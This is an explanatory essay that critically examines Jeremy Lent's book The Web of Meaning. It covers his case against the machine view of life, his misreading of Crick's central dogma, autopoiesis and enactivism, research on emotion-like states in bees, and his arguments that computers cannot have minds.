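# Jeremy Lent's The Web of Meaning: life, mind and the computer metaphor

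## The book and its case against seeing nature as a machine

Jeremy Lent's *The Web of Meaning* (2021) is a work of popular philosophy about what living things are, how human minds fit among them, and what sort of society would suit them. Lent argues that life and mind are self-organizing processes, not machines, and that a civilization built on seeing them as machines is destroying what it depends on. He founded an online credit card company, took it public, and left to care for his sick wife. The company then failed in the dot-com bust. He spent more than ten years researching where people find meaning, which led first to *The Patterning Instinct* (2017), a cultural history, and then to this sequel.

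Lent's *Introduction to The Web of Meaning* (2021) begins at a family tea in London, where a character called Uncle Bob tells his relatives that everyone looks out for themselves, that all of nature works this way, and that capitalism turns this selfishness into progress. Lent reduces the speech to a few basic claims, including "Nature is just a very complex machine", and sets out to show that each is flawed. He thinks this matters because he holds, as in the earlier book, that a culture's worldview shapes its values and those values shape history.

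Lent divides the book into six parts, each titled with a question. "Who am I?" contrasts conceptual intelligence, his term for abstract, analytical thought, with animate intelligence, the adaptive, felt intelligence that he says humans share with all life. "Where am I?" contains his case against seeing nature as a machine. The next three parts ("What am I?", "How should I live?" and "Why am I?") deal with the purpose of life, values and personal identity. The last, "Where are we going?", is a single chapter on how to reach an ecological civilization, a society whose economy and institutions follow principles taken from healthy ecosystems.

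Lent draws on systems science, which studies how interactions among parts produce the behavior of a whole, and on Buddhism, Taoism and Indigenous thought. His most distinctive source is Neo-Confucianism, a synthesis that Chinese philosophers began under the Song dynasty, some eight centuries before modern systems science. *The Great Separation and Other Backstories*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, explains that these thinkers believed everything consists of *qi*, a moving flow of energy and matter, and that the principles organizing it, *li*, matter just as much. To investigate the *li* of a plant, they looked at its relations to the soil, the weather, its neighbors and its own history. Lent thinks systems scientists have rediscovered this approach. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence for his argument because he chose which strands of each tradition to compare. Whether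 a cell is a machine is a question for cell biology, so his argument has to be judged on the biological evidence.

### Reductionism as a method and as a worldview

Lent accepts reductionism as a method, which explains a whole by studying its parts. In *Nature Is Not a Machine* (2021), an essay Resilience published the same summer as the book, he credits the method with electrical grids, airplanes, antibiotics and the internet. He objects to the further belief that the parts explain everything. In New Society Publishers' *Author Interview with Jeremy Lent*, he calls this belief "ontological reductionism" and describes it as a leap of faith, because it assumes that a method that has worked on many things will work on all of them. Stated this way, the inference is plainly bad, and a person can reject it and still use observation, hypothesis and testing as before.

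It is less clear that anyone makes the inference. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist whom Lent treats as the leading voice of the machine picture, disowned the position in 1986, writing that "Nobody is really a reductionist in any sense worth being against" (quoted by the blog Debunking Denialism, 2012). The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two readings of reductionism, as NetFuture recounts. The bland reading, which he thought everybody should accept, is that everything that happens, whether it involves Supreme Court justices or avalanches, obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. The preposterous reading is that scientists should drop the vocabulary of biology or literary criticism and write comparisons of Keats and Shelley in terms of molecules. Dennett thought probably nobody believed this.

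Lent criticizes a position somewhere between Dennett's two readings. He complains that scientists and engineers, emboldened by success, treat organization as a detail, but he doesn't accuse anyone of wanting a molecular theory of Keats. His conclusion is milder than his rhetoric. In *The Sacred Dance of Life*, an extract from the book's fifth chapter, he writes that the reductionist view "needs to be augmented" by attention to self-organized patterns, which a bland reductionist could accept. Much of the remaining dispute is about emphasis, in both the questions researchers pursue and the metaphors they pass on to the public.

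A writer who shares much of Lent's concern for life raises a different objection. Do the Math's *Ditching Dualism #9* (2026) argues that anyone who complains about reducing life to "nothing but" matter has already assumed that matter is dead and that life is something above it. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Lent, because he too believes that non-living molecules organized themselves into the first cells. But if organisms are made entirely of matter, then to claim that nature is not a machine, he has to identify a specific difference between how organisms and machines are put together.

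### From clockwork to code

Lent begins his history of the metaphor with the founders of modern science. Galileo, Kepler and Newton believed they were reading a book God had written in mathematics. In this picture, God was a clockmaker whose mechanism ran by itself once started. Thomas Hobbes asked, "What is the heart, but a spring". René Descartes wrote that he saw no difference between the machines craftsmen build and the bodies nature composes. In an interview with Derrick Jensen about the earlier book, Lent traces the idea further back, to Plato's division of the person into an eternal soul and a corrupt body. In Lent's account, Descartes kept the soul for humans and treated animals as mere machines, so an animal's cry during vivisection meant no more than the note of a piano.

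The computer then replaced the clock as the metaphor for nature. In an essay for Resilience, Lent quotes Dawkins as writing that "life is just bytes and bytes and bytes of digital information", and that a bat is a machine that homes in on insects like a guided missile. He also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page, who put human DNA at about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than a modern operating system, and concluded that "your program algorithms probably aren't that complicated". Lent sees the same thinking in policy. Rex Tillerson, the former head of ExxonMobil, called climate change an engineering problem with engineering solutions, and some researchers have responded to the collapse of bee populations by designing tiny pollinating drones.

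Quotations carry a good deal of this history, so their accuracy matters. Nat Dyer (2021), in *Jeremy Lent's The Web of Meaning*, a largely admiring review, notes "the occasional historical quotation taken out of context". The bat shows how a quotation can drift. In the essay, Dawkins writes that a bat is a machine. In the conversation with Jensen, Lent recalls him as having said "something like" seeing *nothing other than* a very complicated machine. The added words turn a claim about how bats work into a claim about everything a bat is, and the second claim is the one Lent needs to attack. (The "just" in the line about bytes, on the other hand, is Dawkins's own in Lent's quotation.)

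Lent holds that the worldview drives the history, but the causation may also run the other way. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog compares his account with that of the economist Jason Hickel, whose *Less Is More* (2020) begins with European elites enclosing common land and colonizing other continents. Hickel argues that the philosophy separating mind from nature served to justify these seizures, which the new economy required. If he is right, replacing the metaphor would leave the economic system in place. Lent's own remarks partly allow for this. In a dialogue in Kosmos Journal, he and Joyce discuss how colonialism, capitalism and the scientific conquest of nature arose in the same period and place, and Lent describes the longer history of separation as a set of reinforcing feedbacks. That account is more believable than one in which ideas alone steer events, though it makes the machine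 metaphor one cause among several.

### The genome as a computer program

Lent's main scientific example is DNA. He says that after James Watson and Francis Crick found the molecule's structure in 1953, biologists came to describe the genome as a program, a master code, a blueprint, or a set of instructions for building an individual. The geneticist Walter Gilbert used to open public lectures by holding up a compact disc and announcing, "This is you!"

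In his Resilience essay, Lent counters this picture with the facts of gene regulation. DNA does nothing by itself. A gene becomes active only when the right combination of proteins switches it on, and the cell made those proteins by reading other genes. The causation is therefore circular, because genes determine proteins, which determine which genes the cell reads. Lent presents this as overthrowing what he calls the "central dogma" of molecular biology. He attributes the dogma jointly to Crick and Watson and states it as the rule that information flows only one way, from the gene to the rest of the cell.

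The biology in that argument is sound, but its description of the dogma is wrong. Crick coined the term alone, and he meant something narrower. DNA and its chemical relative RNA are chains built from four kinds of unit, called bases. Proteins are chains built from twenty kinds of amino acid, and the cell translates one chain into the other by reading three bases for each amino acid. The biologist Matthew Cobb (2017) recounts in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* that Crick, in his 1957 lecture on the subject, defined information as "the determination of a sequence of units". The dogma is about which kinds of chain can determine the order of units in another chain.

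With three kinds of chain, there are nine possible transfers. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) explained how he had sorted them in 1958, and the later findings fit his scheme.

| Transfer of sequence | Crick's view in 1958 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| DNA to DNA, DNA to RNA, RNA to protein | Almost certainly occurs | Occurs in cells generally |
| RNA to RNA | Almost certainly occurs | Occurs in cells infected with certain viruses |
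| RNA to DNA | No evidence, but possible | Occurs; researchers found the viral enzyme responsible in 1970 |
| DNA to protein | No evidence, but possible | Seen only in an artificial cell-free system |
| Protein to protein, RNA or DNA | Does not occur | No known case |

The last row is the central dogma, which Crick stated as "once (sequential) information has passed into protein it cannot get out again". He reasoned that translating forwards takes very elaborate machinery, which was unlikely to run in reverse, and nobody had seen any trace of separate machinery for translating back.

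A protein that switches on a gene changes whether, when and how much the cell reads an existing DNA sequence, without writing any sequence into the DNA. Crick had anticipated this confusion. The second of four points he listed as common sources of misunderstanding is that the dogma "says nothing about control mechanisms". Gene regulation is a control mechanism, so Lent's circle does not contradict the dogma.

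The harder cases don't overturn it either. According to the summary in Lent's *The Harmonic Dance of Life*, his fifth chapter also covers epigenetic changes, chemical marks that silence or activate genes without altering their sequence. In Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, Cobb explains that animals mostly erase these marks before eggs and sperm form, and that even the marks some organisms do pass on fade within a few generations. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, make other proteins misfold in the same way without changing their amino acid sequence.

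Lent has some excuse. Watson's 1965 textbook gave students a simpler version, DNA to RNA to protein, and many still learn this as the dogma. Crick was irritated enough to suggest in 2003 that a colleague planning a talk on exceptions should call it "Watson's Dogma". Information also does pass from proteins to genes if the word covers any influence that makes a difference, which is a reasonable way to use it, though not the way Crick did.

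Lent has refuted the idea that genes are a blueprint. A blueprint fixes the finished building in advance and somebody else does the work, whereas a cell's genes produce different results depending on which proteins are already present. Page's remark is the best illustration of the harm the computer metaphor can do. His figure is about right as a count of letters, since roughly three billion bases at two bits each come to 750 megabytes before compression. But he drew a conclusion about the whole working system from the size of the sequence alone, which leaves out everything needed to read it. Crick made this point in 1970, in a passage that Asimov Press reprints. He did not believe that all information sits in nucleic acid, and he gave the example of the enzymes and ribosomes that a cell needs to make proteins, which define the genetic code without being part of the message.

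The program metaphor is harder to refute than the blueprint metaphor, because ordinary software is full of loops in which the output of one routine decides which routine runs next. Cobb describes microbes that carry genes for alternative enzymes and make each one only when they detect the substance it acts on, which a programmer would recognize as a conditional statement. Circular causation alone therefore doesn't separate a cell from a computer. A better candidate is that the cell's "program" also builds and repairs the equipment that runs it, which no ordinary software does for its processor. Lent takes up this idea when he moves from gene regulation to autopoiesis, the process by which a cell continually makes its own parts and boundary. His case against the machine picture rests much more on autopoiesis than on anything about the central dogma.

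Lent proposes replacing the machine with metaphors from the arts. He considers the symphony, a favorite of cell biologists, but rejects it because a symphony has a composer and a conductor. He prefers an improvising jazz band, and likes a dance even more. He wants a metaphor to reflect the biology accurately and to lead people to treat the Earth with more reverence, but a metaphor could do the second without the first. Jazz players and dancers have intentions before they start, so using either image assumes that life is purposive, which Lent still has to argue for.

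### How critics received it

Most of the outlets that covered the book were already sympathetic to its outlook. Dyer, reviewing it in the environmental magazine Resurgence & Ecologist, found it convincing "in large part", but had reservations about Lent's description of living things as energy flows and about replacing a civilization's foundations while people are living in it. Marian Van Eyk McCain, writing for the ecological-spirituality group GreenSpirit, had no reservations and predicted that Lent's two books would become a classic. Kosmos Journal ran its dialogue, and Kevin Lindsay interviewed Lent for a New Books Network podcast on systems and cybernetics. A contributor to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, which was further from Lent's outlook, read him "slowly and with pleasure", footnotes included, but remarked that one is rightly wary of grand narratives.

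*The Web of Meaning* won a gold and a silver in the 2022 Nautilus Book Awards, the silver in the category of science and cosmology. The biologists Frans de Waal and Eva Jablonka praised it in endorsements used in its publicity. Another endorser, Satish Kumar, is editor emeritus of the magazine that ran Dyer's review. The best-known praise for Lent's work is for his earlier book, *The Patterning Instinct*, which the Guardian columnist George Monbiot called the most profound and brilliant book he had read this century. David Blanks's review in the Journal of Big History also covers that earlier book.

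A search found no reviews of the book by philosophers of mind or cognitive scientists. The nearest thing is *Jeremy Lent*, a recording from the California Institute of Integral Studies (CIIS) of an online event in August 2021. In it, Lent discusses the book with Matthew Segall, who teaches philosophy at CIIS.

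## Life and mind as one self-organizing process

Lent's best argument that a cell is not a machine is that it makes itself. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Lent uses their idea to explain what life is and, much less convincingly, to argue that mind extends down to single cells.

### How a cell makes itself

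A cell takes in nutrients through its membrane. Reactions inside break the nutrients down, release energy and build new molecules, including the ones that make up the membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together and controls what enters and leaves. If the membrane dissolved, the reactions would stop, and if they stopped, nothing would repair it. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, the philosopher Evan Thompson (2022) stresses that the cell keeps this organization while replacing its molecules.

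Maturana and Varela set two conditions for life. The network of processes must keep regenerating itself, and it must mark itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. They left out reproduction because a thing has to exist as an individual before it can make another. Tibor Gánti, who proposed a rival theory of minimal life, included heredity, reasoning that only life that lasted for generations could have given rise to the life we know.

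A cell's ability to stay ordered can look like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never falls. But a cell isn't isolated. Its own entropy can fall, provided that the entropy of its surroundings rises at least as much:

ΔS(cell) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

Cells meet this condition by taking in energy-rich food or sunlight and giving off heat and simpler waste. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, which raises the entropy of a room at 293 kelvin by about a third of a joule per kelvin every second.

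In his 2021 essay for Resilience, Lent writes that the first cells brought about a "temporary, local reversal" of the second law. Entropy did fall locally, but the law still held. He also writes that cells turn entropy into order by ingesting it, when in fact they take in low-entropy material and expel entropy. More importantly for his argument, a refrigerator also lowers the entropy of its contents by warming the kitchen. So although thermodynamics explains how a cell can stay ordered, only the cell's self-production could be a reason to deny that it is a machine.

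Some familiar non-living things fall short of the definition. A candle flame comes close, because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it and its reactions regenerate some of the short-lived molecules that keep combustion going. But a flame builds no membrane, and its edge is only the zone where fuel meets oxygen. A virus particle has a well-defined shell but no metabolism, and the infected cell makes the new shells. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but a factory made its parts, a householder chose its target, and it can remain undamaged even if the room freezes.

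The original definition was too broad, however. Thompson explains that researchers have found that a simple bubble can meet both conditions if its membrane catalyzes its own production, even with no metabolism inside. The enactivist theorist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a further requirement, adaptivity. A living system must detect whether it is drifting toward breakdown and act to move away from it. A flame also fails this test, since it does nothing to avoid a draft.

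Maturana and Varela themselves called living things "autopoietic machines", which is awkward for Lent. Thompson (2004) says in *Life and mind* that they meant any system whose operation depends on how its parts relate, whether or not somebody built it. Thompson contrasts this with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism produces within itself whatever makes it, whereas explaining a machine requires looking outside it. Rosen also argued that no computer could fully simulate a system closed in this way. Thompson concludes only that, if Rosen is right, organisms are not machines. Autopoiesis gives Lent a real difference between cells and the machines people ordinarily build, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a machine that produces itself.

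### From self-production to sense-making

In 1970, Maturana concluded that "living as a process is a process of cognition", whether or not the organism has a nervous system. By cognition he meant acting effectively in the surroundings an organism depends on, rather than forming an inner picture of them. Varela, Thompson and others developed this into enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity of a living body dealing with its surroundings. Enactivism is part of a wider movement called embodied cognitive science. In a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson (2018) contrasts this movement with the traditional computational view of the mind and its neglect of the body.

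The enactivists' standard example is a bacterium looking for sugar. It swims in a straight line as long as its receptors detect a rising concentration. When the concentration drops, it tumbles at random until it happens on a better direction. Its sensing and its movement therefore depend on each other. Sucrose exists whether or not any bacterium is present, but as Thompson points out, nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food. It is food only for an organism with the right metabolism. Varela called the bacterium's activity sense-making, because the organism treats things as good or bad for its own continuation.

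Thompson's 2004 version of the argument has five steps. Life is autopoiesis, and autopoiesis produces an individual. An individual brings with it a world of things that matter to it. That world is the sense the organism makes of its environment, and making sense of an environment, by perceiving and acting in it, is a minimal form of cognition.

The philosopher Margaret Boden objected to the last step. She thought the argument confused cognition with adaptation and that the stricter word would be better. Thompson replied that adaptation is a condition every living thing meets for as long as it survives, while cognition is the activity that keeps it meeting that condition. The distinction is fair, but nobody has to call that activity cognition. A person who reserves the word for animals with brains can accept every fact about the bacterium. If "mind" means only sense-making, then whether a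 cell has a mind is partly a choice of vocabulary.

### Animate intelligence, *li* and natural attractors

Lent means more than that. In *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (2023), an essay for Resilience, he describes a cell that has thousands of sensors in its membrane and "knows" what is inside it, which molecules it needs and when something requires repair. He closes the description with a line from Thompson's 2007 book *Mind in Life*: "Where there is life there is mind." Lent puts quotation marks around "knows", but he uses none when he writes that each cell "must be aware of itself as a self". Thompson's line can be read as a claim about sense-making, which is different from self-awareness.

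The cell is Lent's simplest example of animate intelligence. His chapter on animate intelligence, *The Original AI*, also covers IQ tests, plants and the moods of invertebrates. He contrasts animate intelligence with conceptual intelligence, which he links to the prefrontal cortex and to thinking in symbols, but he sees the two as connected. Following the linguist George Lakoff, he holds that abstract ideas grow out of bodily experiences such as up and down or empty and full. When both kinds of intelligence work together in a person's identity, values and choices, Lent calls this integrated intelligence, and he thinks compassion and wisdom depend on it.

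For scientific support, Lent turns to the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Antonio Damasio, who each distinguished a basic form of consciousness from a more reflective one, and to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who contrasted intuitive and analytical thinking. These are reasonable parallels for a division within the human mind, but they are poor evidence that a person's intuitive side is the same kind of thing as a cell's activity, because they all come from research on humans. A hunch and a bacterium's swim toward sugar both happen without words, but that doesn't show they are the same kind of thing, because digestion happens without words too.

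Lent's Chinese source for the idea that organization matters as much as material is *li*, the Neo-Confucian term for the patterns that organize energy and matter. Harold Roth, a scholar of religion at Brown University, traces the word to the natural veins along which a skilled artisan can split a block of jade. From there it came to mean the patterns along which all things move and interact. The image helps Lent because the veins are a feature of the stone rather than something added to it.

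Lent's modern counterpart to *li* is the "natural attractor", a pattern of behavior that a system settles into and returns to after a disturbance, as a clock's pendulum recovers its regular swing after a nudge. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 150*, a conversation about the book recorded in late 2021, Lent says he took the idea from what scientists call strange attractors and renamed them because he finds nothing strange about them. He applies the term to organisms, rivers and ecosystems, and defines a system's "spirit" as the attractor that gives it its lasting character. He suggests that people respond to this spirit in a portrait of someone long dead. Rutt, who had warned Lent that he dislikes the word "spirituality", accepted the definition and moved on to another topic.

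The renaming also widens the idea. Mathematicians generally call an attractor strange when it has an intricate, fractal structure, and the usual examples are chaotic systems, whose motion never exactly repeats. A steady heartbeat needn't have a strange attractor. Rivers also have natural attractors in Lent's sense, so the concept, unlike autopoiesis, can't separate living things from the rest of nature. Saying that a river has a spirit in this sense is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the river wants or feels anything.

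### Acting, having purposes and feeling

In a few paragraphs of his 2021 essay, Lent goes from describing cells that maintain themselves, to calling life "intrinsically purposive", to describing a plant's inner life as "a rich plethora of complex experience". He makes three linked claims: organisms act adaptively, they have purposes, and they feel. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in strength.

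We can see organisms act adaptively by watching bacteria under a microscope, but showing that they have purposes takes more argument. In their early work, Maturana and Varela called living things "purposeless systems". Varela changed his mind late in life, in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, whom Lent also quotes. Thompson reconciles the two positions by noting that a self-producing network can be described without mentioning any goal. But once the network is in an actual environment, some conditions help it continue and others harm it, and the organism acts on the difference. In this sense, purpose is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended anything.

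This is a defensible kind of purpose, and it's enough to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat. Lent tends to use terms that suggest something richer, such as an organism's "inner sense of purpose". He also seems to take the opposite position when talking to Rutt, where he explains the Taoist idea of *wu wei* as action without trying to achieve anything. The Taoists saw this in animals, plants and nature generally, and Lent contrasts it with the goal-directed action of humans. The two positions are compatible only if "purpose" means self-maintenance in the first and conscious aims in the second.

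In a 2022 paper, Thompson asks whether the enactivist account of life implies that all organisms are sentient. He defines feeling as having some quality that is pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. The argument that all organisms are sentient starts from the premise that living things respond to events as good or bad for them, and adds that to do so they must feel drawn to some things and repelled by others. Thompson accepts the premise but finds no good support for the addition. Responding to what is good or bad for you doesn't by definition involve feeling it, and biologists don't need to invoke feeling in bacteria as long as they can explain the bacteria's behavior without it.

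He adds that the immune system and insect colonies may also count as self-maintaining systems that make sense of their surroundings, yet people don't usually think of either as a single subject that feels. Lent discusses bees, ants and termites in *The Tao in My Own Nature*, a chapter on nature's self-organized intelligence. If he wants to infer feeling from self-organization, he has to explain why the inference applies to a bee but not to its hive, or accept that the hive feels too.

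Some researchers think they can close the gap. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška point out that anesthetics that make humans unconscious also stop plants and single-celled organisms such as paramecia from responding. If anesthetics always worked by suppressing feeling, this would be strong evidence that these organisms feel. Critics reply that the drugs affect cells in many ways, so a loss of response needn't be a loss of feeling.

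Even *Mind in Life*, the source of the line Lent quotes, tentatively limited sentience to animals with nervous systems. Thompson no longer finds his reasons for that limit compelling. He now thinks the case for restricting feeling to animals is also inconclusive, because any test for sentience relies on a theory of consciousness, which in turn relies on prior assumptions about which creatures are sentient. He says he has no trouble seeing feeling in films of bacteria, though he doesn't offer this as proof. His work supports Lent on adaptive action and a modest kind of purpose, and it is compatible with Lent's view that all life feels, but it gives little reason to believe that view.

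### The evidence on bees and plants

The evidence for animals is better. Lent writes that bees "have been shown to feel anxious when their hives are shaken". This kind of claim comes from an experiment by Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*. They put individual bees in harnesses and trained them over 12 trials to tell apart two mixtures of the same two odors. A 1:9 mixture signaled sugar water, and the reverse mixture signaled bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. Then they shook half the bees, rather than a hive, on a laboratory mixer for 60 seconds to imitate an attack on the colony, and tested all the bees on both mixtures and three in between.

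The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 undisturbed ones to extend their mouthparts toward the mixture that signaled the worse outcome, and toward the new mixture closest to it. They responded to the sugar mixture as readily as before, so the shaking hadn't simply reduced their appetite. In a separate group, shaking roughly halved the dopamine in the bees' blood and cut serotonin by about two thirds. Anxious people also tend to read ambiguous signs as bad news, and researchers use the same kind of test to assess the welfare of dogs and rats.

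Bateson and colleagues state that their results don't allow any claim about subjective feelings in bees, but they say it is inconsistent to accept this kind of evidence as proof of anxiety in a dog and reject it for a bee. That seems right, though one could also be consistent by doubting the evidence for the dog.

The shaken bees became better at ignoring the bad odor, so stress may simply have sharpened their sense of smell. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, ruled this out in bumblebees with a stricter design. They trained 48 bees to enter one chamber for 50% sugar solution when a screen showed one color, and another chamber for 30% solution when it showed a second color. They then shook 16 bees, briefly trapped 16 under a sponge and left 16 alone. Every bee still chose correctly when it saw the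 trained colors, but stressed bees were more likely to choose the chamber with the poorer reward when they saw a color in between. On a scale of colors from 1 (rich reward) to 5 (poor), the point at which a bee was equally likely to choose either chamber was 3.38 for undisturbed bees and 2.55 for shaken ones. One weakness is that the experimenter knew which bees had been stressed.

These results make it hard to treat insects as rigid automata, and a review article, *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), considers an emotion-like bias the most likely explanation for them. But researchers in the field use "emotion" to mean a state that changes an animal's body, judgment and behavior together. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sets consciousness aside to study the parts of emotion that can be measured, whereas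 Lent's word "feel" implies consciousness.

Lent's claims about plants have weaker support. He writes that they remember, learn and allocate resources as a community through underground fungi, a system the ecologist Suzanne Simard calls the "wood-wide web". His 2023 essay cites the 1997 paper in which Simard and colleagues reported a net transfer of carbon between tree species in the field, meaning that one species gained more carbon than it gave up. Allocation would also require the trees or the network to direct the carbon according to need, since a substance can drift from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. In 2023 the ecologists Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema published a critique of popular claims about these fungal networks. The evidence for learning is thin too. Thompson knows of one report, from 2016, that a plant had learned to associate two stimuli, and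 a later team failed to replicate it. Confirming either allocation or learning would provide evidence of adaptive behavior, but a plant's "complex experience" would remain as speculative as before.

### Patterns and energy flows

In his review, Dyer objected that Lent's description of humans and other living things as "patterns of energy flows" or "negative entropy" seemed reductionist. This criticism is awkward for Lent because his book blames reductionism for so much. Calling a friend a pattern of energy flows does seem to leave out most of what matters about them.

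Lent replies that reductionism explains a whole by its parts, and a pattern isn't a part. He told Love and Philosophy, in *Pattern, Meaning and Integration with author Jeremy Lent* (2024), that the patterns between things often matter more than the things themselves. He made a similar point to Rutt, noting that a pattern can survive the replacement of every component. Awalt-Conley, in *Neo-Confucianism and Physicalism*, describes a view of this kind, in which large-scale patterns help to explain what their components do. On this view, "Birds chirp because it is morning", even though their chirping is part of what makes it morning.

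This answers the charge of reductionism in the strict sense, but Dyer still has a point about the wording. "Pattern of energy flows" could describe a candle flame as well as a friend. It leaves out self-production and sense-making, the features that led Lent to say organisms are special, so he would do better to keep to those terms. The reply also makes it harder for Lent to explain why, as he insists, the pattern of human intelligence couldn't exist in a different material, because it treats an organism as a pattern that outlasts its material.

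## Whether a computer could have a mind

If a person is a pattern that outlasts its material, a computer could perhaps carry the same pattern. This is substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on a pattern of organization, not on the material that carries it. Lent rejects the claim for humans. He also thinks machines feel nothing, although he fears they could become intelligent enough to end civilization. These views are consistent, but his argument against machine minds has gaps.

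### Two claims about brains and computers

People who call the brain a computer may mean only that it resembles a digital computer, or they may mean that thinking is some kind of computation, which a brain happens to carry out. This broader claim is the computational theory of mind.

A standard computer does not much resemble a brain. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that such a computer performs very fast, mostly sequential operations on binary digits, in hardware that stays the same, while a brain is slower and mostly analog, does a huge number of things at once, and changes constantly. Lent attacked the comparison before he wrote the book, in *The Dangerous Delusions of Richard Dawkins* (Resilience, 2017). He complains there that science magazines describe the mind as "software" for the body's "hardware", and that this picture tempts "techno-visionaries" to seek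 immortality by downloading their minds.

The computational theory is compatible with all of these differences. A computation goes from one state to the next by a rule that can be stated without mentioning any material. Someone adding 27 and 35 can write digits on paper, slide beads on an abacus or press keys on a calculator. If thinking works like this, a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it leads to. Cogburn's *The Simulation That Failed*, a post that attacks the theory, credits it to the philosophers Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett, and summarizes it as defining minds "not by what they're made of, but by what they do". The theory is attractive largely because it explains how a physical object could reason at all, since every step can be mechanical while the whole sequence follows the rules of logic.

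The strength of the theory's claim also depends on what "computer" means. The word originally meant a person who did arithmetic. Schwitzgebel notes that if a computer is anything that can follow the step-by-step procedures Alan Turing described, then humans are computers, because they sometimes follow such procedures. If the word covers only programmable digital devices, it excludes the analog computers that engineers have built.

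Lent's 2017 wording fits the broader claim better than he may have intended. He writes that a neuron's physical makeup is "intrinsically linked to its computations". He thus denies that the computation can be separated from the neuron, but grants that neurons compute. He therefore objects more to substrate independence than to computation. The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2026) argues against the computer analogy itself, while Gonçalves (2025) tries to reconcile enactivism with computation.

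The book addresses the subject indirectly. In his introduction, Lent attacks the machine picture of nature without mentioning the idea of minds as software. In a summary on the book's Goodreads page, a reader reports that Lent blames Plato, Descartes and the philosopher David Chalmers for turning an ordinary inner split, between the thinking "I" and the felt self, into an unbridgeable one. The reader also reports Lent's view that the *li*, or pattern, of people we have loved lives on in us, and compares this idea to Douglas Hofstadter's work. If so, Lent already allows a person's pattern to exist partly outside that person's body, though only in other living bodies.

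### Lent's argument about machine intelligence

Lent made his explicit case about machines in his June 2023 essay for Resilience. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Human concepts grow out of bodily experience.
2. Feeling depends on a living body that regulates itself.
3. Machines have no such body.
4. So machine intelligence is "purely analytical", and nobody can move a human mind to new hardware as they would move data from an old computer to a new one.

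Lent takes the premise about concepts from Lakoff. He barely argues for the premise about feeling. In a note, he refers readers to Damasio's *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) for an explanation of why human intelligence isn't substrate independent.

The conclusion combines two questions: whether anyone could copy a particular human mind, and whether a computer could have a mind. Copying a file is easy because engineers designed computers so that only the bits matter. Two memory chips can differ in many physical details and still hold the same file. Nobody designed the brain that way, and nobody knows which of its details a copy would have to preserve. Lent is right that copying a mind is nothing like copying a file. But a computer's mind would not have to be a copy of a person's, so the difficulty of copying doesn't settle whether machines can think or feel.

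### Concepts without a body

The way humans came to think abstractly needn't be the only way. Many children learn to count on their fingers, but adults can count without them, and so can a calculator. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* says that embodied and traditional approaches to the mind disagree about, among other things, whether something a mind depends on, such as a notebook, is part of that mind. Lakoff's work is evidence that human abstract thought depends on the body, but Lent needs the further claim that nothing could think abstractly without one.

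Language models make that claim harder to defend, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. That text describes prices as climbing, moods as sinking and schedules as filling up. These metaphors imply that something that has climbed can fall and that something full has no room for more. A model can learn these relations without ever having climbed anything. Lent could reply that the model still doesn't know what climbing is like. That is a good argument that the model lacks experience, but a weaker argument that it can't reason. People blind from birth use the vocabulary of sight competently, though they have other senses to draw on and a language model may have none.

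Lent also calls the idea of a pure thinking faculty a "Cartesian myth", which is in tension with his later statement that machine intelligence "really is purely analytical". If abstract thought needs a bodily scaffold, machines without one should be bad at it. If machines are good at it, the scaffold is only how humans come to think abstractly. Lent has to accept the second conclusion, because his fear of superintelligence assumes that machines could out-think people.

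### Feeling and staying alive

The premise about feeling is more promising. Gardels (2026) explains in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* that Damasio thinks feelings began as signals of success or failure in an organism's effort to survive. Thirst, for example, is how an animal experiences a shortage of water. Naked Capitalism's *Book Review*, which covers a later book by Damasio, reports his view that uploading your consciousness would be like experiencing a meal by reading the recipe.

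This explains why animals would have the feelings they do, but not why regulating a body should feel like anything. Chalmers called the general question, why any physical process comes with experience, the hard problem of consciousness. One Goodreads reviewer complains that Lent dismisses Chalmers's work on it "out of hand". That would be a serious omission, because unless Lent can say why self-regulation produces feeling in organisms, he has little basis for saying that nothing else could.

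Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a more careful case in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, the prize-winning essay that Gardels quotes at length. Seth thinks people expect intelligence and consciousness to occur together because humans have both, and because they project human qualities onto things that resemble humans only superficially. He then gives two reasons to doubt that consciousness is an algorithm.

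One reason is that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from what it is. A neuron constantly repairs itself and remakes the conditions for its own existence. Seth sees no evolutionary pressure for brains to keep software apart from hardware, since they never have to exchange programs, and he argues that maintaining the separation takes a lot of energy.

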